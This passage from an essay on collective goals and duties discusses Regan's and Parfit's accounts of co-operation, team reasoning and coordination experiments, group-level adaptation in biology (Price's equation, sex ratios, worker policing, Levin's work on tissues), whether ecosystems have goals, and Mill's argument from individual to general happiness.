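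One remedy is to copy every constraint into every sub-task. This works for a rule that each agent can follow separately, such as not using a customer's postcode as a stand-in for race, but less well for a limit on the team's combined output. Suppose five agents each choose ten of the 50 articles in the news task, where the 5 per cent limit allows two false articles. If each agent may include one, the list could contain five, twice the permitted percentage. If no agent may include any, the rule is stricter than the client asked for and may reduce views. An agent that checks the finished list can apply the limit exactly, provided that it can recognise false articles and send the list back.

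## What does a collective duty require of each person?

Sometimes a group has a duty that nobody has divided among its members. Suppose the bathers on a beach ought to form a chain to reach a drowning swimmer, and nobody has assigned them tasks. Each bather has to work out their own duty from the group's, and they can get this wrong even if they all want exactly the same result.

Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. In effect, everyone's objective is G, the total good. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, tests this theory on two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other. The numbers in the table measure how good the whole world will be, so the two have no conflict of interest.

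| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, the result is 6. Each has done the best he can, because pushing alone would have reduced it to 0, so both have acted rightly by act-utilitarian standards. They would also have acted rightly if both had pushed, and the result would have been 10. So a group can satisfy act-utilitarianism while doing worse than it could, although a group that does as well as it can always satisfies it.

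It seems obvious that both should push, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill who understood the situation would. Regan replies that this doesn't follow from act-utilitarianism, however obvious it may be. If Poof doesn't push his button, for whatever reason, the theory tells Whiff not to push his. Pointing out that their positions are symmetrical doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the result were 3 if both pushed, 4 if exactly one did and 0 if neither did. Two people in identical positions would then have to act differently to get the best result.

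Another idea is to credit each person with an equal share of what the group achieves. Regan imagines a hundred people, any sixty of whom can produce a joint benefit, while each could instead do 1 unit of good elsewhere. Suppose the benefit is worth 110 units and ninety-nine people have joined. The last person's share would be 1.1, so on this view he should join too, although he would add nothing. If the benefit is worth 50 units and fifty-nine people have joined, the next person's share would be about 0.83, so he should stay away, although his joining would produce all 50.

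### Co-operating with the willing

Regan wants a theory to be "adaptable", meaning that however many people follow it, they together produce the best results they can, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory of the form "do the act that …" can achieve this. The button example shows roughly why. If Poof is not going to push, the theory must require Whiff not to push either, because if Whiff alone followed it and pushed, the result would be 0. The same applies to Poof. So when neither pushes, both have followed the theory, but they get 6, which is less than they could have produced together.

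His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, therefore also covers how people decide. Each person should be ready to join in producing the best result, identify who else is ready and able, and find out how the rest will behave. They should then work out the best plan for those who are ready and do their part in it. If Poof is ready, the plan is for both to push their buttons. If Poof is not ready and will not push, Whiff is in a group of one and should not push either. Two people who fail to push out of selfishness have not followed this theory, although they may well have satisfied act-utilitarianism.

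The procedure looks circular, because Whiff can count Poof as a co-operator only if Poof correctly counts Whiff as one. Regan answers with a detailed version that takes finitely many steps, and proves that it works. He only partly answers other objections. Poof might be so contrary that he becomes unwilling to co-operate whenever Whiff believes him willing, and willing whenever Whiff doesn't. Whiff then can't have the correct belief that the theory requires. Following the procedure also takes time, and a mad telepath might threaten to blow up Macy's department store if he catches Whiff following the procedure. Whiff could use the same procedure to decide whether to use it, but the telepath might object to that as well. Regan concludes that no theory can be perfect in this respect, and that his comes close because such cases are rare.

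In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) thinks none of this is necessary. Act-utilitarians can keep their claim about individuals and add that a group acts rightly only if it produces the best outcome its members could together produce. When neither person pushes, each has acted rightly but together they have acted wrongly. This is no more contradictory than saying that two people are each weak but strong together.

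To decide what Whiff should do, Parfit distinguishes what is right given all the facts from what is right given the evidence. In one of his examples, miners are trapped in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability, and the water is rising. Closing gate 1 saves ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing gate 2 does the reverse, and closing gate 3 saves nine either way. On the evidence, the rescuers should close gate 3, although another gate would certainly save more. Similarly, Whiff should push if he has good reason to expect that Poof will. With Regan's numbers, he should push if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is above 3/8, so even odds are enough.

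This works well for two strangers who both see that 10 is better than 6, but less well where a bad pattern has lasted for years. If neither has ever pushed, Whiff has good evidence that Poof won't push tomorrow, so under Parfit's rule he should again leave the button alone. Under Regan's theory, this would be a failure if both were willing to change. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, reaches a conclusion close to Regan's by considering political action. He argues that people who think about their options collectively can make better outcomes available than strict act-utilitarians can, so utilitarians have reason to reject act-utilitarianism as a complete account of moral reasons.

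### Duties to one's own children

Whiff and Poof have the same aim, but ordinary morality gives people different aims, since most of us think parents should put their own children first. Suppose Nadia and Omar have one child each and can't communicate. Each child faces two harms, one of size 2 and one of size 3. Each parent has time either to spare their own child the smaller harm or to spare the other's child the larger one. The table lists the total harm to Nadia's child and then to Omar's, so lower numbers are better.

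| | Omar helps his own child | Omar helps Nadia's child |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia helps her own child | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nadia helps Omar's child | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever Omar does, Nadia's child suffers 2 units less if she helps her own child. The same is true for Omar. The two parents are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both are conscientious. If both do their duty as parents, each child suffers 3 units, whereas each would suffer only 2 if both parents chose otherwise.

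In a 1984 book, Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they thereby achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. He thought two-person cases were rare but cases involving many people were common. For example, when poor fishermen all catch as much as they can to feed their families, fish stocks decline and all their children eat less.

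Act-utilitarianism can't be self-defeating in this way, because it gives everyone the same aim. Egoism can, but Parfit didn't consider this an objection, because egoism is a theory of what is rational for one person, and each egoist still does the best they can for themselves. He argued that morality has to address the question "How should we all act?", and that an answer is bad if it makes things worse for everyone by their own standards. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) describes Parfit as concluding that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

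Parfit therefore proposed revising it. In these cases, ideally nobody should give priority to their own children. If some parents won't co-operate, the others should still contribute as long as they believe that enough will do so. Suppose there are ten families with one child each, and each contribution takes 3 units of benefit from the contributor's child but gives every child, including that one, 1 unit. With three contributors, each contributor's child gains 3 − 3 = 0, the same as if nobody had contributed. With four, each gains 1, so four is enough. But any parent who withdrew would make their own child better off by 2, so a parent following the ordinary duty to their own child would never contribute.

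A defender of ordinary morality might object that Parfit assumes only outcomes matter. He replied that he was judging by each parent's own aim, which is for their own child to suffer less. A defender might also say that the results are regrettable but that it would still be wrong to neglect one's child. Parfit answered that this assumes the rule in dispute. Changing the aim to caring for one's child oneself does not help either. Two parents might each be able either to care for their own child a little or to enable the other to do much more for theirs. If both chose the first, each would do less for their own child than if both chose the second.

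Parfit's premise that morality must succeed collectively is easier to resist. Baum (2025) discusses a similar view, on which morality's core function is to coordinate collective action. But some people think that Nadia owes her duty to her child, not to a code that everyone could follow. Parfit pointed out that if Nadia and Omar could talk, ordinary morality would require them to promise to help each other's child. This is true, but a promise would create a new obligation and give each of them a reason to rely on the other. Without one, Nadia may help Omar's child, and her own child will suffer both harms if Omar does not help hers.

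Parfit also accepted a limit on what a collective duty requires. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If they love their children, they may be unable to choose the other's three, and would then save two children in all instead of six. Parfit still thought it better, on the whole, for parents to go on loving their children.

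### From "we ought" to "I ought"

What each person must do in a rescue can depend heavily on the rule for deriving individual duties. A car has pinned a motorcyclist to the road, and lifting it takes three people. Dina and Emil are willing to help, but Frank, the only other bystander, refuses. Two people can't move the car at all. The table applies four rules to this case and to the buttons.

| Rule | Whiff, if Poof will not push | Dina, if only Emil will help |
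|---|---|---|
| Do your part whatever others do | Push, which brings about 0 | Strain at the car in vain |
| Do your part if enough others will do theirs | No duty to push | No duty to lift |
| Do what is best given what others will do | Don't push, which preserves the 6 | Call an ambulance |
| Help to create a group that can act | Persuade Poof, if there is a way | Persuade Frank, or stop a passing driver |

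One possible rule is that each person should do their part whatever others do. People rely on this rule when they ask, "What if everyone did that?" It would be ideal if everyone followed it, but someone who follows it alone can do great harm. On a milder version, people always have some reason to play their part in a good joint action, but the likely results of playing it alone may outweigh that reason.

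In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz argues that a group can have reasons to act, and that a member may then have a reason to do their part, but only if the others will do theirs. He adds that a group's reasons to do good never change what any individual ought to do. The buttons case suggests why. If Poof is going to push, the results alone already give Whiff a sufficient reason to push. Other collective reasons, plausibly including a joint promise, can change what an individual ought to do. Jedenheim replies that Dietz's principle has counterintuitive implications of its own.

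If a person's duty depends on what others will do, it is also easier to find an excuse. If Dina, Emil and Frank are all unwilling, each can truthfully say that not enough people would have helped. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas (2015) argues that people are excused only if they reasonably doubt that the others will act and are ready to act if the others do. The three unwilling bystanders fail the second requirement. Dina would meet it if she were ready to lift the car should Frank change his mind.

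Act-utilitarianism requires each person to do what is best given what others will do. Frank Jackson defended a version of Parfit's verdict that a group can act wrongly even when none of its members does. On this view, three unwilling bystanders have done wrong together by not lifting the car, but none of them has done wrong individually, because none could have moved it alone. Many people will find this too lenient, but the rule also requires each person to consider how the others would respond to being asked. If Frank would help after a firm request, act-utilitarianism requires Dina to make one.

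Stephanie Collins holds that a group can have a duty only if it is an agent with its own procedure for making decisions. Unorganised bystanders have only individual duties, which may include taking steps to organise. In *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) holds that such bystanders can have a duty together, and that each of them then has derivative duties to help set up and promote the joint effort. She thinks they may be permitted to use force to make others comply. Wringe agrees that collective duties exist and argues that they explain individual duties without being reducible to them.

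In practice, the rules suit different moments. While Frank might still change his mind, Dina can do the most good by trying to persuade him. Once he has driven off, she should do what is best without him. Unlike the other rules, Regan's theory still treats Dina and Emil as a group of two with a best plan of their own. One of them might call the ambulance while the other warns the traffic.

A group's duty may not settle what each member should do, even when everyone is willing. If five people are ready to lift a car and three are enough, it is still unclear which three should lift. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares this to party guests who together have a claim to the whole cake, which leaves open how much each guest gets. Similarly, a student society that ought to organise a protest needs someone to get the permits and someone to paint the banner, but its members could divide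 these tasks in many ways. Schulz therefore argues that deriving individual duties always requires a further principle for distributing the work. The work could go to the strongest, or to those who did least last time, and people who fully agree on the collective duty can still disagree about which principle to use.

### What should we do?

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson describe two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, at a burning building with two children in one room and one child in another. The neighbours can rescue the children in a room only if both go there, and they can't communicate. Going to the room with two children is obviously right. But if each asks "What should I do?", the answer depends on where the other will go, which depends on where the other expects their neighbour to go. Both going to the room with one child is also a Nash equilibrium.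 *Team Reasoning* notes a third equilibrium in games with these payoffs, in which each player chooses the better option a third of the time, so Agnetha and Benny would save an average of two thirds of a child.

Agnetha might assign even odds to Benny's choice. Going to the room with two children would then save one child on average, and going to the other room would save half a child. Blomberg and Petersson object that if she knows Benny is rational, she can predict that he will make the same calculation and choose the same room, which contradicts her assumption of even odds. The objection is sound for ideally rational people who know everything about each other's rationality, but a real neighbour who is unsure how Benny thinks can still use Parfit's method.

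Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed a different solution, called team reasoning. Each person asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions, and does their own part in it. Team reasoning differs from caring more about the group. Agnetha and Benny already want to save as many children as possible, but neither can choose a room on that basis alone. Team reasoning lets them compare pairs of actions directly, and the best pair is for both to go to the room with two children.

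Blomberg and Petersson use this to explain how two strangers can have a duty together. Each must be able to see the situation from the group's point of view and deliberate about what it ought to do. They deny that this gives either person an individual duty to contribute. A simplified version of a case by the philosopher David Copp fits their view. Two people ought to complete a rescue of two strangers, but one then learns that her own child is in danger, and perhaps she ought to go to her child. Schwenkenbecher disagrees about the basis of a shared duty, arguing in *Collective Moral Obligations* that people have one precisely when they are required to reason as "we". On Collins's account, each person reasons individually and grows steadily more confident that the others will do their part in the best plan.

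Experiments show that people often coordinate better than individual reasoning alone would explain. When Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 chose heads, which is no better than tails but is the obvious choice. Two of the 42 picked at random would have matched about three quarters of the time.

Team reasoning predicts that people will sometimes choose a slightly worse option because it is easier to coordinate on. In one of Parfit's examples, two rescuers save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C, and nobody if they choose differently. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so rescuers who picked between them at random would save five people on average. A team should therefore choose A. Experiments with games of this kind have had mixed results. One of a pair of studies found strong support for team reasoning,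 while the other supported a rival theory, on which people guess what others would pick if they didn't think much and respond to that guess. Later work found that people were less inclined to choose the best option for the team when each alternative would have paid everyone more if they had all chosen it.

Coordination also gets harder when interests differ or groups grow. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues in 2008, pairs choosing between two options sometimes matched less often than chance when their payoffs differed by as little as 2 per cent. In a 1990 study by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, people in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7. Each person's pay rose with the lowest number in the group and fell the further their own number was above it. They earned $1.30 each if all chose 7 and $0.70 each if all chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another chose 1 got only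 $0.10. In the first round, 31 per cent chose 7 and 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth, 72 per cent chose 1. People may start by asking what "we" should do, but few keep acting on the answer when they see that others don't. When the same two people played repeatedly, however, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

Collective duties often involve so many people that no single contribution appears to matter. In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will divide it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If effects that nobody notices don't count, none of the thousand people has a reason to pour, though together they could relieve all the men's thirst. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses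 similar reasoning to deny that individuals have a duty to cut their own greenhouse gas emissions. Schulz replies that such a duty is a share of a collective one, so it doesn't have to depend on the effects of one person's emissions.

Other philosophers answer that the effects of single acts are enough, provided we count small chances. Parfit gave the example of an American voter who has a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit per person. For someone who cares about everyone, that could easily justify the effort of voting.

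Kagan (2011) applies the same idea to buying meat. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. If you don't know whether your purchase will trigger an order, the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more is produced. Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains contain buffers. If a supermarket orders chickens by the thousand and its weekly sales are always between 10,300 and 10,700, one customer has almost no chance of changing an order. The average effect across all shops may still be one chicken per purchase, but that average won't apply to a customer who knows how this shop works.

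Kagan argues that even unnoticeable effects involve thresholds of this kind. A man who drinks nothing says he is in agony, and a man who drinks a pint says he is fine. If he is given the pint a thousandth at a time, his answer must change at some step. If each step is equally likely to be the one that changes it, a pint shared among a thousand men changes one man's answer on average, which does about as much good as giving one man the whole pint. A man's answers may waver from one moment to the next, but the probability that he says he is fine must still rise from 0 to 1 over the thousand steps, an average of one in a thousand per step.

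Parfit first appealed to what the thousand people do together, but he had changed his mind by 1988. In another of his cases, each of many torturers presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an unnoticeable amount. Suppose a torturer's nephew presses a button when the machines have already been half primed, either by other torturers or by a flash of lightning. The effect on the victims is the same either way, so Parfit thinks the objection to pressing the button must be the same too. Likewise, a person has just as good a reason to add water to a half-full cart if the water already in it is rain as if other people poured it in.

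Expected effects can't explain why an act is wrong when the person is certain that it will change nothing. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, either bullet would have killed him, and each gunman knew the other would fire. If they had agreed to it beforehand, Parfit can say that each did wrong by agreeing, since neither would have fired otherwise. If they hadn't, he can fault them only for their motives. Someone who thinks each gunman plainly did wrong by firing, whatever his motive, still has a reason to judge acts partly by what people do together.

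## When do organisms, colonies and ecosystems have goals of their own?

Unlike people, cells, bees and trees can't agree on what they should do together. Yet biologists say that a body defends its temperature, that a colony sends foragers where food is richest, and that a forest recovers from a fire. Each statement could describe something the whole pursues, or just an effect that its parts happen to have.

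In 1966 the biologist George Williams warned against confusing a herd of fast deer with a fast herd. Each deer is fast because its faster ancestors escaped more predators than their slower neighbors did. The herd moves quickly as a result, but speed did not evolve because it helps the herd. Sober and Wilson retell another of his examples in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. Worms improve the soil as they digest it, but their guts evolved because digestion feeds the worms, so the better soil is a by-product. By Sober and Wilson's definition, a trait is an adaptation for some effect only if it evolved because it had that effect. A trait can therefore benefit a group for thousands of years without being an adaptation for that benefit.

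### Selection between groups and within them

An equation that George Price published in the early 1970s separates two ways in which a gene can spread. In the form that Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, use,

change in average p = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the amount of the gene that member j of group i carries, and wᵢⱼ is that member's expected number of surviving offspring divided by the population average. Their averages over group i are pᵢ and wᵢ. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

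Suppose that some squirrels warn their group about hawks, at some risk to themselves, and that offspring always take after their parent.

| | Warners | Offspring per warner | Offspring per silent squirrel | Warners among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42 |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 |

Warners do worse than their silent neighbors in both groups, so their share falls from 80 to 76 per cent in the first and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. But the first group has far more offspring, so the warners' share of the whole population rises from 50 to about 57 per cent. Selection between groups adds 12 percentage points, and selection within them takes away about 5. The rise can't last unless the groups regularly break up and re-form with many warners together, because silent squirrels would otherwise take over each group.

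The first term can be positive even for deer, because herds with more fast deer leave more offspring, although no deer gains from another's speed. Gardner and Grafen acknowledge the same problem with eyesight. Sober and Wilson answer that a herd of zebras is not a group with respect to running speed, because one zebra's speed doesn't affect the survival of the rest. On their view, the same animals can form a group for one trait but not another.

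### When a group can stand in for an agent

In 2009, Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists can predict the effects of natural selection by treating each group as an agent that tries to maximise its own reproductive success. They listed six conditions that would have to hold. For example, no rare new gene should be able to spread if every group is already doing as well as possible, but at least one should be able to spread if all groups are doing equally badly.

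All six links hold when the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold when the members differ but competition between them is completely suppressed, so that all members within a group have the same expected number of offspring. If members differ and can compete, none of the links is guaranteed.

Fully suppressing competition within a group makes the members' objectives factored, as in a well-designed team, because a member can raise its own expected reproduction only by raising the group's. As in such teams, it can also leave the group stuck at a poor equilibrium, because an improvement may require several members to change together. If the change depends on a new gene, its carriers may never end up in the same group while the gene is rare. Clones avoid this problem because a mutation in the founder changes every member at once.

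No real species meets either condition perfectly. Gardner and Grafen think it is reasonable to speak of a group's goal where selection within the group is negligible, which they consider true of some species and clearly false of most. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the result to insect colonies with one queen and workers that never reproduce. All six links hold in these colonies, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves. If the workers' genes matter, the links hold only when the queen is related to the workers, since otherwise she can't pass on the genes that make a colony do well. Colonies in which one queen does all the reproducing are rare, and researchers have described them only in some stingless bees and ants. If workers also lay eggs, or a colony has several reproducing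 queens, all six links fail.

Sober and Wilson reject this test as too strict. They agree that selection between groups is not enough to produce a group adaptation, since selfishness may still take over completely. But a trait that helps the group can become almost universal despite some selection against it within groups, and they would call such a trait a group adaptation. They also object that Gardner and Grafen use a looser standard for individuals. Gardner and Grafen hold that, however strong selection between groups is, individuals evolve to maximise inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on the reproduction of all its relatives, itself included, weighted by how closely related they are. They therefore find individual adaptation even in a population of clonal groups, where all selection is between groups. Sober and Wilson think this violates a principle they credit to Williams,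 that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level.

Both sides expect the same genes to spread, so the dispute is largely about what to call the result. The strict test has an advantage for deciding whether a group has a goal. If a group passes, anyone who knows what would help it can predict the direction of selection on every trait. If selection between groups is merely stronger than selection within them, that prediction may be right for the trait under study and wrong for others. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis*, add that the links can be understood in two ways, with different implications.

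### Sons and daughters

Sex ratios show how far the interests of a group and its members can diverge. The geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why the sexes are about equally common in most species. If males are rare, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female, so parents who tend to have sons have more grandchildren, and the shortage disappears.

Hamilton (1967) pointed out that this assumes males compete for mates across the whole population. He considered species in which n females lay their eggs on one host, the young mate only with one another, and the mated daughters leave to find new hosts. The group sends out the most daughters if it has just enough sons to fertilise them. But a mother with extra sons gains matings with the other mothers' daughters. If the mothers are unrelated, the stable proportion of sons is

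(n − 1)/2n

The formula gives 25 per cent for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten. For one mother it gives 0, which *Adjustment of sex allocation to co‐foundress number and kinship* interprets as just enough sons to fertilise her daughters.

Suppose two mothers lay 20 eggs each, and a single son can fertilise any number of females. Each mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise, because both lead to grandchildren. The table lists the first mother's score, then the second's.

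| | Second mother has 1 son | Second mother has 5 sons |
|---|---|---|
| First mother has 1 son | 38, 38 | 24.7, 43.3 |
| First mother has 5 sons | 43.3, 24.7 | 30, 30 |

Each of the two mothers does better with five sons than with one, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With one son each, they would together send out 38 mated daughters, but with five each they send out 30. Ten mothers lose more, sending out 110 daughters instead of 190.

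Frank (1986), in *Hierarchical Selection Theory and Sex Ratios*, derived models of this kind from Price's equation. Selection within groups pushes the proportion of sons up towards a half, and selection between groups pushes it down towards the minimum. The two balance at 25 per cent. That sex ratio does not maximise the group's success, but it is much better for the group than an even one would be.

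The sex ratios of many species fit Hamilton's theory, but some are closer to the group's optimum than it predicts. *Mutually beneficial host exploitation and ultra-biased sex ratios in quasisocial parasitoids* describes a wasp whose mothers share hosts. In 110 broods, 3.2 per cent of the young were male, and each mother had about 0.8 sons on average, regardless of the number of mothers. Relatedness between the mothers would explain only a small part of this. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (2023) considers infanticide and dominance by some of the mothers. If mothers could destroy one another's sons, having extra sons would bring little advantage.

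### Holding the parts to a common goal

Even a single organism contains parts that can compete. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that functions belong to traits while goals belong to whole organisms. For example, a meerkat's alarm call has a function, but the meerkat itself tries to warn its companions. Attributing a goal to an organism presupposes what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they all contribute to one overall end.

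An organism's behavior sometimes serves more than one goal. A liver fluke can make an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climbing serves the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, while the ant's other behavior still serves the ant. A biologist who assumed that the ant had a single goal would misunderstand its behavior.

Okasha thinks that agent talk in evolutionary biology is usually metaphorical, but that it captures a real pattern wherever there is unity of purpose. In his view, a worker bee that eats another worker's egg does not want anything, because its nervous system is too simple. It still makes sense to say that the bee "wants" the queen's young to survive, if this means that egg-eating evolved because it has that effect. Gardner (2019) adds that people solve some logical problems much more easily when they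 involve agents with goals, so the metaphor also helps biologists find hypotheses.

Unity of purpose is common in organisms because they suppress internal conflict. Hamilton calculated what could happen without this suppression, using the example of a mutant Y chromosome. Sperm carrying it always fertilise the egg, so males with the chromosome have only sons. If one male in a thousand has it at first and each female has two offspring, the chromosome spreads until the population dies out, with the expected number of females falling below one by the fifteenth generation. A mutation elsewhere in the genome that disabled the chromosome would also spread, because its carriers could have daughters when females were scarce. Ordinary meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, prevents most such conflicts by giving both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on.

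Cancer is a similar conflict between cells. An animal's body begins as one cell, so its cells start out genetically identical, and a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation through the animal's eggs or sperm. But mutations make cells differ as they divide, and a line that divides faster than its neighbors will spread within the body even if it eventually kills the animal. This is selection within the group, which Price's second term measures. Bodies limit it partly through programmed cell death, in which damaged cells destroy themselves. Starting each generation from a single cell also helps, because most cancers then die with the body they arose in.

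Honeybee workers police one another. They can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own sons and 1/4 to the queen's sons. If the queen has mated equally with k unrelated males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 1/8 + 1/(4k), or 0.15 for ten males. A worker would therefore do best to raise her own sons, but she also gains by eating other workers' eggs and leaving the queen's. When all the workers eat one another's eggs, laying them is hardly worth the effort. Visscher estimated in 1989 that only about one adult male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son.

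Gardner and Grafen cite policing as a reason to treat a honeybee colony as nearly a single agent. But they deny that policing is an adaptation of the colony, because the colony becomes an agent only once policing exists. Sober and Wilson reply that selection can act between colonies before the colonies are agents. If policing lowered the fitness of the workers who did it and spread because it helped their colonies, it would be a group adaptation. The relatedness figures show that honeybee policing can be explained without selection between colonies, though such selection may have reinforced it.

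### From cells to tissues

Shared genes explain why the cells of a body have a common interest, but not how cells that sense only their immediate surroundings can build a face. To address this question, Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, defines a goal differently, as a state that a system works to reach and returns to when disturbed. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within limits, while a tissue can restore the shape of an entire organ. Levin argues that cells come to pursue larger goals together by exchanging electrical and chemical signals, which let each cell respond to conditions far beyond its own edges.

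In a 2012 study, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin disrupted the development of tadpoles' faces. Over the next few months, misshapen and misplaced jaws and gill arches moved towards their normal form, some by routes not taken in normal development. If these structures had followed a fixed sequence of movements, the faces would have stayed deformed.

Okasha doubts that returning to an endpoint is enough to count as having a goal, since a marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom. He thinks a better criterion might be an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps bring it about. Flatworms provide some evidence of such a state. When researchers including Levin briefly blocked the channels between cells in flatworm fragments, some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the worms regrew two heads. Their genes had not changed, so the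 new target was apparently stored in something other than the genes.

On Levin's account, a cancer cell has lost contact with the signals that tie it to the tissue, and its goals have shrunk to its own survival and growth. Bennett's *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) generalises this idea. He defines a collective as having an identity when at least one policy is acceptable to all its parts. If constraints from above are so tight that no such policy remains, some of the parts may carry on without the rest. He calls this "cancer-like" by analogy, and the claim follows from his definitions rather than from evidence about tumours.

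Levin also proposes that cells bind themselves together by sharing stress, by which he means a signal of how far a system is from its target state. Suppose a cell is in the wrong place and a neighbor that is in the right place blocks its way. The neighbor is not stressed, so it stays put. If the first cell's stress signal leaks into the neighbor, the neighbor becomes stressed too and starts to shift, which may let the first cell through. In effect, getting the first cell into place has become part of the neighbor's own goal.

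Shreesha and Levin tested this in 2024 with a computer model in which simulated cells rearrange themselves into a target anatomy. Populations whose cells shared stress reached the target faster than those that didn't, and their cells influenced others further away. This supports the claim that sharing stress can help cells co-ordinate, but the programmers supplied both the target and the rules, so the model can't show that living tissues acquire their goals this way. Stress in this sense doesn't imply felt suffering, since a thermostat also registers how far a room is from its set temperature. Whether any whole made of many parts can suffer is a separate question.

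### Ecosystems

The American ecologist Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". In 1980, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed this into a theory that judges the value of a community's members by the good of the whole community. He concluded that hunting deer might even be a duty where they had become too numerous.

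Harley Cahen replied in 1988 that ecosystems have no interests for anyone to respect. He accepted that a living thing without consciousness, such as a plant, could have interests, but only if it had goals. An ecosystem's tendency to recover from disturbance looks like a goal, but he argued that it is a by-product of what individual organisms do for themselves. If a hard winter kills most of the perch in a lake, the survivors have more food, so they raise more young. Within a few years perch are as common as before, although each fish was only feeding and breeding.

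The cells of a tadpole's face respond only to local conditions, as the perch in a lake do, but they have a different history. Tadpoles that could build working faces left more descendants, so the cells' responses evolved partly because of the face they produce. Lakes do not usually have offspring that inherit their character, so selection between lakes has had little opportunity to shape how perch behave. Selection among the perch may even harm the lake, since traits that help an individual outcompete its neighbors are frequently bad for the ecosystem, as Wilson (2024) writes in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*.

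Cahen's argument therefore depends on how ecosystems evolve, and an experiment in 2000 showed that they could evolve differently. Swenson, Wilson and Elias grew plants in pots with communities of soil microbes. They started each new generation with soil from the pots with the largest plants or, in a separate line, the smallest. Over many generations, the choice of soil affected how large the plants grew. The microbial communities responded to selection as wholes, but only because the experimenters used selected communities to start new ones. A natural community that regularly reproduced as a unit might meet Cahen's condition, but most forests and lakes do not reproduce this way.

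Even if Cahen is right, people can have good reasons to protect a forest. Callicott himself traces value to the feelings of those who value things, and people can value a forest that has no goals, as they value a mountain. But if a forest has no goals, the case for shooting deer that are stripping it bare must rest on what the forest means to people and on the other creatures that live in it.

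## Does "avoid suffering" keep its meaning when it is applied to a population?

Nearly everyone tries to avoid their own suffering, and one might conclude from this that a population ought to avoid suffering too. The best-known argument of this form is John Stuart Mill's argument about happiness in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He argued that because each person desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons".

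The fact that people desire happiness doesn't prove that happiness is desirable, because people desire plenty of things they shouldn't. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests that it may still be evidence, since if happiness isn't desirable, all of humanity has made the same mistake. It is at least as plausible that people's desire to avoid suffering is evidence that suffering is undesirable.

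The step from each person to all persons drew more criticism. Seth (1908) reported that critics had "with one consent" accused Mill of the fallacy of composition or of division, though Seth could not believe Mill had made so glaring a mistake. Skinner (2012), in *Mill’s argument for the greatest happiness principle*, compares the argument to saying that porcelain is hard to break because it consists of atoms, which are hard to break. The aggregate of all persons is not itself a person, so it has no good in the sense that a person does. Ann's happiness can also be good for Ann without being good for Bob.

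In 1868, Mill replied to a question from Henry Jones about the sentence, explaining that he meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's is a good and C's is a good, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". In the same letter, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*, he denied having meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, although he thought it would be in a good state of society and education.

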